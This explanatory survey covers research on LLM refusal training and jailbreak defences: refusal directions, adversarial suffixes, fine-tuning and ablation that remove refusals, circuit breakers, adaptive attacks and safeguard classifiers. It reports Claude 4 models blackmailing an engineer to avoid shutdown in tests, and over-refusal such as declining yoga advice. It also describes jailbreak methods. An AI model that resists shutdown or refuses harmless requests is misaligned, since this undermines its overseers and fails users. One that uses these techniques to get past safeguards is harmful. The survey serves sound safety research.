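The training made Llama only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the judge preferred Llama's answers 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it.

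This is the best evidence that dependence on the opening was a cause of these failures, because the attacks became less effective when the researchers changed the depth of the training. But half the new examples were ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement may come from extra refusal training of the usual kind. The suffixes also still worked between a quarter and a half as often as before, so either the training still did not go deep enough or suffixes do something besides forcing an opening.

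Other researchers have extended the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one that learns directly from people's preferences, without a reward model. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the staged method suppressed the text 2.7 times as strongly on average over three models (9.0 against 3.3 on the paper's scale). It also made the models more resistant to supplied openings. The standard method's score was still well above zero, which again suggests that the effect of ordinary training weakens after the opening but does not disappear.

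Models may also hold information that could stop a harmful answer halfway. In an experiment reported in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers interrupted answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then examined the model's activations at that marker. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more easily a simple classifier could tell it from a harmless one from these activations. Activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. In normal writing, the information that an answer is harmful therefore has little influence on what comes next.

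### One direction inside the network

A model's activations at one position are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in this space was enough to control refusal, which could in principle have depended on a complicated pattern across all the dimensions.

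"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the refusal direction (the measure that Ball and colleagues later applied to suffixes) and removed it from the activations while the model was running, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Without the direction, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers.

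Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma replied that it could not provide this information because yoga might be dangerous.

Erasing the direction hardly affected other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9 before, and scores on science and mathematics questions also barely changed in the largest model of each family. The exception was a test of truthfulness, on which those models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that this test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. These results fit Yudkowsky's picture very well, because the models already had the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, and what held it back was easy to separate from their other abilities.

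Arditi and colleagues complicated this with a second test, in which they ran 159 harmful requests on six of the models, with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
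| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Even with the refusal direction removed, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave a harmful answer to fewer than one request in 20 when it had its system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. The refusal direction evidently wasn't the only thing preventing harmful answers. Further analysis suggested that the prompt's content did not fully explain the result, and that the Llama models may respond more strongly to system prompts than Qwen does. An attacker with a private copy of the model can leave the prompt out, but the result is still informative about how the model works.

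The team also tested how an adversarial suffix affects values along the refusal direction. In the smallest Qwen model, 128 harmful requests produced high values, and adding a random string of the same length changed them little. Adding a working suffix lowered them to about the level of harmless requests. Much of the signal came from a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These heads normally drew on the harmful request, but with the suffix added they drew mostly on the suffix. The experiment covered one suffix on one small model, although the later measurements by Ball and colleagues are consistent with its results.

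### More than one direction

Later work has upheld the finding about control but revised the explanation for it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each switch refusal on or off. Some of these directions seem to reflect distinct mechanisms.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether the way a model refuses depends on its reason for refusing. They assembled 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including requests that were harmful, needed abilities the model lacked, or left out necessary information. One set contained harmless requests that looked harmful. They calculated a direction for each set and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.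 Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions had nearly the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal. The model might cite a policy with one direction and ask for missing details with another. Removing the direction for safety refusals was more selective. Refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. To suppress refusals broadly, Joad and colleagues had to remove a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets.

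They explain this with a finer analysis that breaks activations into separate features. The different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, but each also had others. A single direction is therefore enough to control safety refusals from outside, but it doesn't capture everything that happens when a model refuses.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the "refusal direction" could represent either harmfulness or refusal. It is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses.

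Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished between how Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B represent harmfulness and how they represent refusal. They focused on cases where a model wrongly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They measured the model's activations at the last token of the user's message and again after the fixed formatting markers that separate the message from the answer.

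At the end of the message, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. After the markers, they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that it refused showed the reverse pattern. So the activations mostly reflected harm at the end of the message and the model's decision after the markers. Leaving out the markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 96% to 59%, so they also seem to affect the decision itself.

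Zhao and colleagues ran a causal test using a question to which harm and refusal should produce opposite answers. They took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. A model that represents the request as harmful should answer yes, while a model that is merely inclined to refuse should answer no. The model answered yes when they pushed its activations along the harmfulness direction, but still answered no when they pushed them along the refusal direction.

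The team tested suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates, and found that certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the model's representation of harm largely intact. A detector that reads this representation performed about as well as Llama Guard 3, or better. In these cases the model still represents the request as harmful but answers anyway, which is close to what the theory of competing objectives would predict.

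This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues, who found that successful jailbreaks made harmful requests look more like harmless ones. The conflict may be partly a matter of labels. Lin and colleagues measured at the last token of the input and drew their axis between harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer, so the axis could represent refusal as much as harm. In Llama 2 7B, successful suffixes also moved harmful requests only about halfway to the harmless group. Plain harmful requests were 85.0 units from that group's centre, those with failed suffixes were 72.6 units away, and those with successful suffixes were 45.5 units away.

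### How easily refusals come off

Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can train it further, and light fine-tuning is enough to remove most refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small number of harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose almost at once from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a similar test, Gemma's share rose from 1.8% to 81.6%.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. After being fine-tuned to summarise conversations, Llama gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful requests, although nothing in the training data was harmful. Training on database queries had a smaller effect (15.4%) and training on school mathematics almost none (3.3%). Gemma barely changed in any of the three cases, so the risk of accidental damage depends a lot on the model and the task.

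Harmful fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the answer, where refusal training had also had its effect. Qi and colleagues tried fine-tuning with a heavy penalty on changes to those tokens and a light one on changes to the rest. The same harmful examples then raised the rate of harmful answers only to 4.6% for Llama and 1.9% for Gemma, and both models still learned the harmless tasks almost as well as before. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this limit on its customers, but it can't protect a downloadable model this way, because people can train that model without the limit.

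The recovery training described earlier did not solve this problem either. It helped Llama keep more of its refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals can be removed without training. They could permanently remove the refusal direction from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed their internal representation of harm. Removing refusals thus looks much like adding them, since a small change alters what the model does but leaves most of what it has learned intact.

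It is less clear that refusals are unusually fragile. A model might lose its politeness or its habit of answering in short paragraphs just as quickly if someone trained it on a few examples of the opposite. The experiments show that refusals are easy to remove, which is what matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a model, but not that they are easier to remove than other behaviors learned through fine-tuning.

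### Training that carries over to new situations

Most of these experiments used models with fairly standard refusal training, so they can't show that every kind of training must be shallow. Anthropic has reported a more encouraging case in a different area of behaviour.

In tests with fictional ethical dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes acted very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this was largely due to gaps in the training. Nearly all the models' harmlessness training had consisted of ordinary chat, while in the tests they worked on their own with software tools. The researchers think that where safety training offers no guidance, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved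 more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These findings fit the idea that safety training changes a model's behavior only in the situations its training data covers.

Researchers tried training the model on situations like the test. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a very similar temptation lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

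A different kind of example worked better. In these conversations the *user* faced a dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Training on them matched the best test result with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour went back up to 19%.

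In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This training resembled pretraining more than chat, and its benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to the usual harmlessness exercises also helped, even though the model didn't need the tools.

If training on advice affects how a model acts alone with tools, it presumably changes something the model draws on in both situations. That seems inconsistent with the idea that fine-tuning can only add narrow patches. However, Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, so their study doesn't show where in the network the change occurs. Their main tests also didn't include an opponent who keeps rewording a request until something works, so a rate near zero on their fixed set of dilemmas describes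 average behaviour rather than the worst case that jailbreakers look for.

The better methods had not settled the matter by the end of the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement about character training, not a measurement of refusals, but the team has access to the internals of current models. The judgement is also compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most direct method generalised badly while the less obvious ones did well.

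### Does shallowness explain the jailbreaks?

Some jailbreaks work because refusal depends on the opening of the response. The suffix search and instructions to start with an enthusiastic phrase both aim to make the model's first few words agreeable. Both would achieve much less if the model were as likely to refuse at the 40th token as at the first, and the recovery experiment confirms this for suffixes on one model. Ordinary training left Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B largely, though not completely, dependent on the opening. But 256 examples were enough to reduce this dependence sharply, so it is a common result of a certain way of training and not a fixed property of language models.

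Shallow refusal training explains the success of disguised requests much less well. In the invented example above, deeper training would lower the 95% chance that a harmful answer continues once it has begun. But a request in Base64 or verse can leave both numbers near their original values, because the model hardly treats it as something to refuse. More practice at recovering would help only if the model recognised the harm partway through its answer. The gaps in coverage that Wei and colleagues described explain these jailbreaks better, and Anthropic's experience with tools is a later example of the same problem.

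There is strong evidence that a single direction controls refusal in open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, although Llama 2 kept much of its resistance when it had its system prompt. But this does not by itself make a model easy to jailbreak, because a model could depend on one direction and still refuse every harmful request. Someone typing into a chatbot can't remove the direction and has to find an input that keeps it from activating. The direction helps explain how a successful suffix works inside the network, but not why such suffixes exist, which must depend on what the network does and doesn't respond to.

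The best-supported finding is that light fine-tuning easily removes refusals, but it is the least relevant to the public jailbreaks, because the people who wrote DAN did not change ChatGPT's parameters. Light fine-tuning and jailbreaks may both work because refusal training changes so little of the model. However, a model that resisted every prompt could still lose its refusals to anyone able to retrain it.

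The argument that early refusal training was shallow rests mostly on analogy for the chatbots that made jailbreaking famous. Comparing a trained model with its base version requires the parameters of both, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published them for GPT-4 or Claude. The failures of those models look much like Llama 2's, so their early refusal training was probably shallow in similar respects. However, Anthropic's training had already made Claude v1.3 ignore instructions to begin its replies enthusiastically, though it still answered requests written in Base64.

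## Could developers fix the problem by retraining on known jailbreaks?

Every jailbreak that users posted showed developers an input on which their refusal training had failed. The obvious response was to patch the system, which means changing it to stop that particular attack. A developer can do this by training the chatbot further on the jailbreak paired with a refusal, adding a warning to the system prompt, or having ordinary software reject any message that contains a certain string.

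OpenAI is known to have used both retraining and blocking in 2023. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven (2023) in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, staff went through the worst examples users had found and discussed how to fix each one. She said they also added the jailbreaks to their training and testing data. OpenAI also had one chatbot attack another to produce more examples. After researchers published adversarial suffixes that summer, WIRED reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each blocked the ones in the paper. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, then sent the magazine new suffixes that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said his team had thousands.

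The evidence about system prompts is weaker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that developers started adding protective instructions around the release of GPT-3.5 and that attackers quickly learned to override them, but it doesn't name the developers.

Publicity strongly influenced what got fixed. In May 2023 Rumman Chowdhury, an organiser of that summer's public hacking test, described the process to Fortune as "scattershot". She said a discovery would go viral on Twitter, and the company might fix it if it was bad enough or the person who found it was influential.

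Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the company had known before it released ChatGPT that jailbreaking was possible. Staff and outside groups had already tried to break the model. Leike was very optimistic that training on attacks would make much of the jailbreaking a lot harder, but he wasn't sure the problem would ever go away entirely.

One reason for doubt is that a patch can stop an attack without removing the weakness behind it. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, published in November 2023, explains this using computer security's distinction between a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, and an exploit, which is a way of taking advantage of it. The researchers had found that a simple repetitive task made ChatGPT output passages of its training data word for word, about 150 times as often as usual. OpenAI could easily train the model to refuse that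 task, or filter it out, but the model would still have memorised the passages and another exploit might retrieve them. Similarly, a model that has learned to refuse the DAN prompt may still be vulnerable to prompts that ask it to play other characters.

### Redwood's attempt to eliminate failures

Adversarial training is a more systematic version of patching. The developer searches for inputs that make the model fail, trains the model on them, and repeats the process with the new version. Ideally, attacks become harder to find with each round, and the model also learns to resist attacks nobody has tried.

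Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this approach before ChatGPT came out. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose the deliberately simple task of continuing a story without injuring anyone. One language model generated the next sentence, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any sentence it classified as describing an injury. The researchers wanted the classifier to catch every injury.

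The researchers trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, mostly from fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. GPT-3 then paraphrased these examples to produce many more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. The three rounds added about 19,000 training examples.

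Attacks became harder to find. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant.

On ordinary stories, however, the training made no difference. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries, and both rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. These rejections barely affected the quality of the stories, because the first model could generate another sentence. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much more annoying, because the user would still need an answer to the original question.

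In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, Redwood Research wrote that the project had fallen well short of its goal. Redwood had first presented the project as more successful, and later said it regretted doing so. After the paper came out, one team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% probability of describing an injury.

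The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise quirks of the contractors' examples. They had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing simple tricks. And most of the examples were borderline, because the contractors had instructions to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which is easiest when the text only hints at an injury.

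Redwood didn't consider this proof that adversarial training fails. The classifier was small and hadn't learned the examples it was given. At a threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' rewritten examples as harmless, although about two thirds of the set described injuries. A larger model with more rounds of training might have done better. But the suspicion about telltale signs fits the later behavior of Claude v1.3. It refused nearly all role-play, including a harmless question, yet other attacks still worked on it.

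### How OpenAI trained GPT-4

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first major test of these methods after the public jailbreaks. OpenAI worked on the model's safety and reliability for six months, and hired more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to attack it. OpenAI used some of their findings as training data, for example to teach the model to refuse requests for help with dangerous chemicals.

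According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), after ordinary RLHF GPT-4 could still give advice on committing crimes, but it also refused innocent requests. An early version, for example, wouldn't say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI thought such faults could arise when its instructions to the people judging the answers were too vague.

OpenAI therefore added rule-based reward models, in which a copy of GPT-4 uses a written rubric to classify each answer as, for example, a refusal in the right style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a harmful answer, or a safe answer. The classification adds to or subtracts from the score that the ordinary reward model gives during reinforcement learning. If the ordinary reward model scores a detailed harmful answer two points above a refusal, and the rubric takes five points off harmful answers, the refusal ends up three points ahead.

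OpenAI also used the rubrics to reward GPT-4 for answering harmless requests. To teach it which requests to refuse, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible, then used the rubrics to check that GPT-4 didn't refuse them.

OpenAI asked people to try to get around GPT-4's intended behaviour and to rank its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks and safeguards, states that training on these rankings made the model more robust but "does not fully solve the problem of 'jailbreaks'".

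OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered 82% fewer disallowed requests than GPT-3.5, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 40 out of 100, GPT-4 would have answered about seven. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. In a test where models continue snippets of web text, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The 82% does not measure resistance to jailbreaks. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the success rate of the role-play prompt AIM fell by less than a quarter from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and the average jailbreak in the collection by Shen and colleagues worked equally often on both models. The comparison is rough because these studies used different requests from OpenAI's, but the training evidently helped much more with plain requests than with jailbreaks.

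OpenAI published examples of jailbreaks that worked on the finished model. In one, GPT-4 gave its usual refusal and then answered again in the role of its opposite, much as ChatGPT had done with DAN. Another put the attack in the system prompt, a method that OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, called the easiest way to jailbreak the model. A later revision of the system card adds that GPT-4 sometimes agreed to have images made from requests in Morse code that it refused in English, which is the kind of gap that mismatched generalization predicts.

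OpenAI also wrote in the system card that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, but that the abilities from pretraining, including the potential to produce harmful content, remain latent. It therefore recommended several layers of protection, including monitoring how people use the model.

### Measuring the cost in refusals

Any developer can reduce the success of jailbreaks by making the model refuse more, so a fair test has to count harmless requests too. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI's later paper on the rubric method, combines the two in one score. If a is the share of answers that are not unsafe and b is the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse, the score is

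F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that refuses everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 0. A model with a = b = 0.9 scores 0.9, while one that is perfectly safe but refuses half of all harmless requests scores 0.67.

### Training against an automated attacker

With the suffix search of July 2023, developers could automate the loop of attack and retraining, but the search was slow. Finding one suffix for a small model took about 20 minutes on a powerful processor, and retraining requires thousands of examples.

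*HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of jailbreaks and defences, includes a faster method for this kind of retraining, called R2D2. It keeps a pool of 180 suffixes and improves a few of them slightly at each training step, instead of starting new searches. The training makes the model less likely to produce the agreeable opening that the attack is designed to produce, and more likely to give a fixed refusal. The model also continues to train on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

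The training took 16 hours on eight processors. It updated eight suffixes at each of 500 steps. A full 20-minute search at each step would have taken about a week on the same processors.

R2D2 worked very well against the attack used in training. The suffix search succeeded 5.9% of the time on the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B and 30.2% on Llama 2 13B. Resistance to every other attack in the test also improved. The improvement was much smaller for attacks unlike the suffix search, such as those in which a second language model writes and revises a readable jailbreak. The researchers concluded that developers might need to train on several kinds of attack.

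*HarmBench* compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them. Within a family of models trained in the same way, larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones, which counts against the 2022 finding by Ganguli and colleagues that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. Some families were much harder to break than others, so how a developer trains a model seems to matter much more than its size.

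### Changing the activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the slow search over text by attacking the model's activations, which an attacker can adjust a little at a time.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) divides a model into two parts. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training alters the prompt and minimises

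loss(g(f(altered x)), good answer)

while latent adversarial training alters what comes out of the first part and minimises

loss(g(altered f(x)), good answer)

The attack searches for the most damaging alteration within a size limit, and the training then teaches the model to give the good answer anyway. Without that limit, the attack could replace the model's whole representation of the prompt.

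Training a model to resist altered activations could protect it from prompts that nobody has written yet, because many different jailbreaks may disturb the activations in similar ways. But some alterations may be impossible for any prompt to produce, and learning to resist those would waste some of the model's capacity.

Circuit breakers also work on the activations, but they target harmful output instead of attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that there are endless ways to ask for bomb-making instructions, but a model has to represent something like those instructions to write them. If training disrupts that representation, it shouldn't matter how the user asked.

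The method uses one set of harmful texts and another of harmless ones. Let h be the original model's activations on a text and h′ those of the model in training. The training minimises

a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful texts + b × ‖h − h′‖ on harmless texts

where cos is the cosine similarity and ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between the two sets of activations. The first term turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, so that the model can no longer continue the text properly. The second keeps everything else as it was. The weight a starts high and falls during training, while b rises from zero. To limit over-refusal, the team included harmless requests that look harmful in the second set.

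The table gives their results for three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The first six rows are attack success rates, and the last is a conversation score out of 10.

| Test | Ordinary refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Suffix search | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
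| Jailbreaks revised by a language model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Conversation score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

R2D2 remained the best defence against suffixes, but attacks in which a language model revised its jailbreaks still succeeded 60% of the time. Circuit breakers worked fairly well against all the attacks and barely reduced conversational performance. On Llama 3 8B, which was already harder to break, they reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%.

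R2D2's loss in conversation quality is less certain than the table suggests. *HarmBench* gives it the same conversation score, 6.0, but gives the ordinary Mistral model only 6.5, so the loss is half a point by those scores and more than 1.5 points by the table's. R2D2 also started from a different version of Mistral, so some of the gap may not come from adversarial training.

Zou and colleagues described circuit breakers as highly robust, even against powerful attacks absent from the model's training. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that a few simple changes to one of the attacks Zou's team had tested raised its success rate to 100%. That attack changes the numbers that represent the user's tokens, which requires a copy of the model and can't be done by typing. Zou's team had called it unrealistically strong, and Schwinn acknowledged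 that the result might not carry over to normal jailbreaks.

The next year, Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers with readable text and also succeeded 100% of the time. The defence had done well against a wide range of existing attacks, but a small change to an existing attack had already revealed its weakness.

### From refusals to rules

Early refusal training showed a model which requests to decline but included little explanation of why, so the model had to infer the rule from examples. In 2024 OpenAI introduced an instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to follow the developer's system prompt over a conflicting message from the user, and to give instructions in web pages or documents the least authority. Under this hierarchy, a user who announces that the rules no longer apply lacks the authority to change them. The hierarchy is less useful when the attack is in the system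 prompt itself, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 example.

In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a training method it had used for o1, which reasons in writing before it answers. The method teaches the model the text of the safety policies and trains it to work out how they apply to a request. In principle this should help with disguised requests, because the model can decode a message or recognize a harmful request inside a story before it starts its answer.

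OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) allows a rough comparison between o1 and two models that answer without such reasoning.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: answer not unsafe | 83% | 92% | 85% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful: not refused | 89% | 92% | 85% |
| Harmless requests with an image: not refused | 48% | 96% | 31% |

Making a model more cautious usually improves the first row and worsens the other two, but o1 did best on all three. This is encouraging for teaching models rules, but o1 differed from the other models in many ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of its safety training. GPT-4.5, released after o1, still refused more than two thirds of the harmless requests with images. OpenAI called getting the boundary right "an ongoing challenge".

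With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved away from training models to either answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the harm in the model's output instead of the intent behind the request. A question about how a pesticide poisons people could come from a nurse or a murderer, and the model has no way to distinguish them. Safe-completion training rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer that is still safe, and penalises unsafe answers in proportion to how serious they are. For the pesticide question, a safe answer might explain the symptoms and treatment but leave out doses.

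In OpenAI's comparison with o3, an earlier reasoning model, GPT-5 was safer on such ambiguous requests and considerably more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. Judging the output should also make some jailbreaks less useful, because an invented reason for asking doesn't make the instructions less dangerous. But the model may not recognize harmful output in an unusual format, and better answers to ambiguous questions don't show that it can resist a determined attacker. GPT-5.4, a 2026 successor, was still vulnerable to the literary and scholarly disguises that Galisai and colleagues tested.

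Other researchers want to keep refusals but improve them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) agrees that training centred on refusal can be shallow and brittle, but its method keeps the line between what a model will and won't answer. When the model refuses, it also gives an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### What happens when the attacker goes second

Most of the defences described so far did well in their inventors' own tests. These tests usually use a fixed collection of jailbreaks or a standard automated attack, designed before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence, see which attempts fail, and choose or adjust an attack in response. This is called an adaptive attack.

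Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences in 2025. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks got past all 12 defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Carefully designed prompt instructions did no better than elaborate training. Two such defenses had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. A third, which searched automatically for the most protective wording, failed against 96% or 98% of attacks, depending on the method. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained on attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four separate detection models let through 71% of attacks.

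Only two of the 12 tests, on circuit breakers and the computer-optimised prompt, involved jailbreaks in the sense of a user trying to get harmful content. The others involved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to hijack an AI system working for someone else. The two problems are closely related because both depend on text that makes a model abandon its training, but the study covers prompt injection more broadly than jailbreaks.

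People were more successful attackers than automated search. More than 500 people joined an online competition and together succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset. In earlier research on image classifiers, simple programs had found attacks far more reliably than people could. A developer who tests only with automated attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that the public will find.

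Nasr and colleagues argue that training on known jailbreaks disappoints because a fixed collection covers a tiny part of what an attacker might try, and the model can learn to handle that part without learning anything general. Work on image classifiers had shown that adversarial training gives meaningful protection only if it generates new attacks against the current model throughout training, and then only against those kinds of attack. R2D2 worked roughly this way, which fits its uneven results.

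The study deliberately gave attackers a lot of computing power. It shows that someone can break these defences but doesn't measure how much work that takes, and a defence that doubles the effort, as Redwood's did, would still count as broken. That extra effort may be enough to deter a casual user. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a limited but useful way to stop unsophisticated attacks. But in 2023 one patient person could get past a patch and everyone else could copy the result.

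*Rapid Response* (2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and patch them quickly, after seeing only a few examples, instead of trying to build a model that resists every attack in advance. A language model writes many variations on each observed jailbreak, and the developer trains on them. The researchers also tested altered versions of each attack, to imitate people adapting to the patch, and checked whether the system began to refuse more harmless requests.

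The training in that study changed a separate model that screened the user's messages and left the chatbot unchanged. OpenAI similarly retrained some of the classifiers that monitor its models after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The company also changed parts of its products and corrected how it enforced its policies.

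## Why did developers add classifiers around the model, and how well do they hold?

Adversarial training, written policies and safe completions change the chatbot itself. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks the text going into or coming out of the chatbot and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak may still work on the chatbot, but the user gets the answer only if the classifier fails to block it.

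Keeping the classifier separate from the chatbot has several advantages. A chatbot has to be useful to the same person who may be attacking it, and jailbreaks such as DAN exploited its training to follow instructions. A classifier only sorts text into allowed and forbidden, so its developer has no reason to reward it for pleasing the user. The developer can also retrain it quickly on a new jailbreak without risking damage to the chatbot's other abilities. And a classifier that reads the whole answer can, like circuit breakers, target harmful output no matter how the user asked for it.

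Suppose a jailbreak gets past the chatbot half the time and past the classifier 5% of the time. If the two fail independently, the attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%, of the time. If the classifier tends to miss the same disguises that work on the chatbot, the success rate could be as high as 5%.

Most of these classifiers are language models, so carefully chosen text can mislead them too. A small classifier may also fail to decode a cipher that the chatbot can decode. This problem motivates Wei and colleagues' principle of safety-capability parity.

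### From offensive text to weapons

OpenAI already had a classifier when it released ChatGPT. In August 2022 it had launched a free moderation endpoint, which scored text for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Developers who used OpenAI's models could send it text and decide what to do with the scores. OpenAI also used it as ChatGPT's content filter. None of its categories covered instructions for committing crimes, so it offered little protection when people asked ChatGPT how to hotwire a car in the first days after its release.

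Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, covered more. Meta fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 14,000 examples to check both requests and answers. Its six categories included planning crimes, illegal weapons, controlled drugs, hate and sexual content. The categories were part of the prompt, so developers could change them without retraining the model. But Llama Guard was a tool for everyday moderation, and Zico Kolter's team bypassed it on the day of its release.

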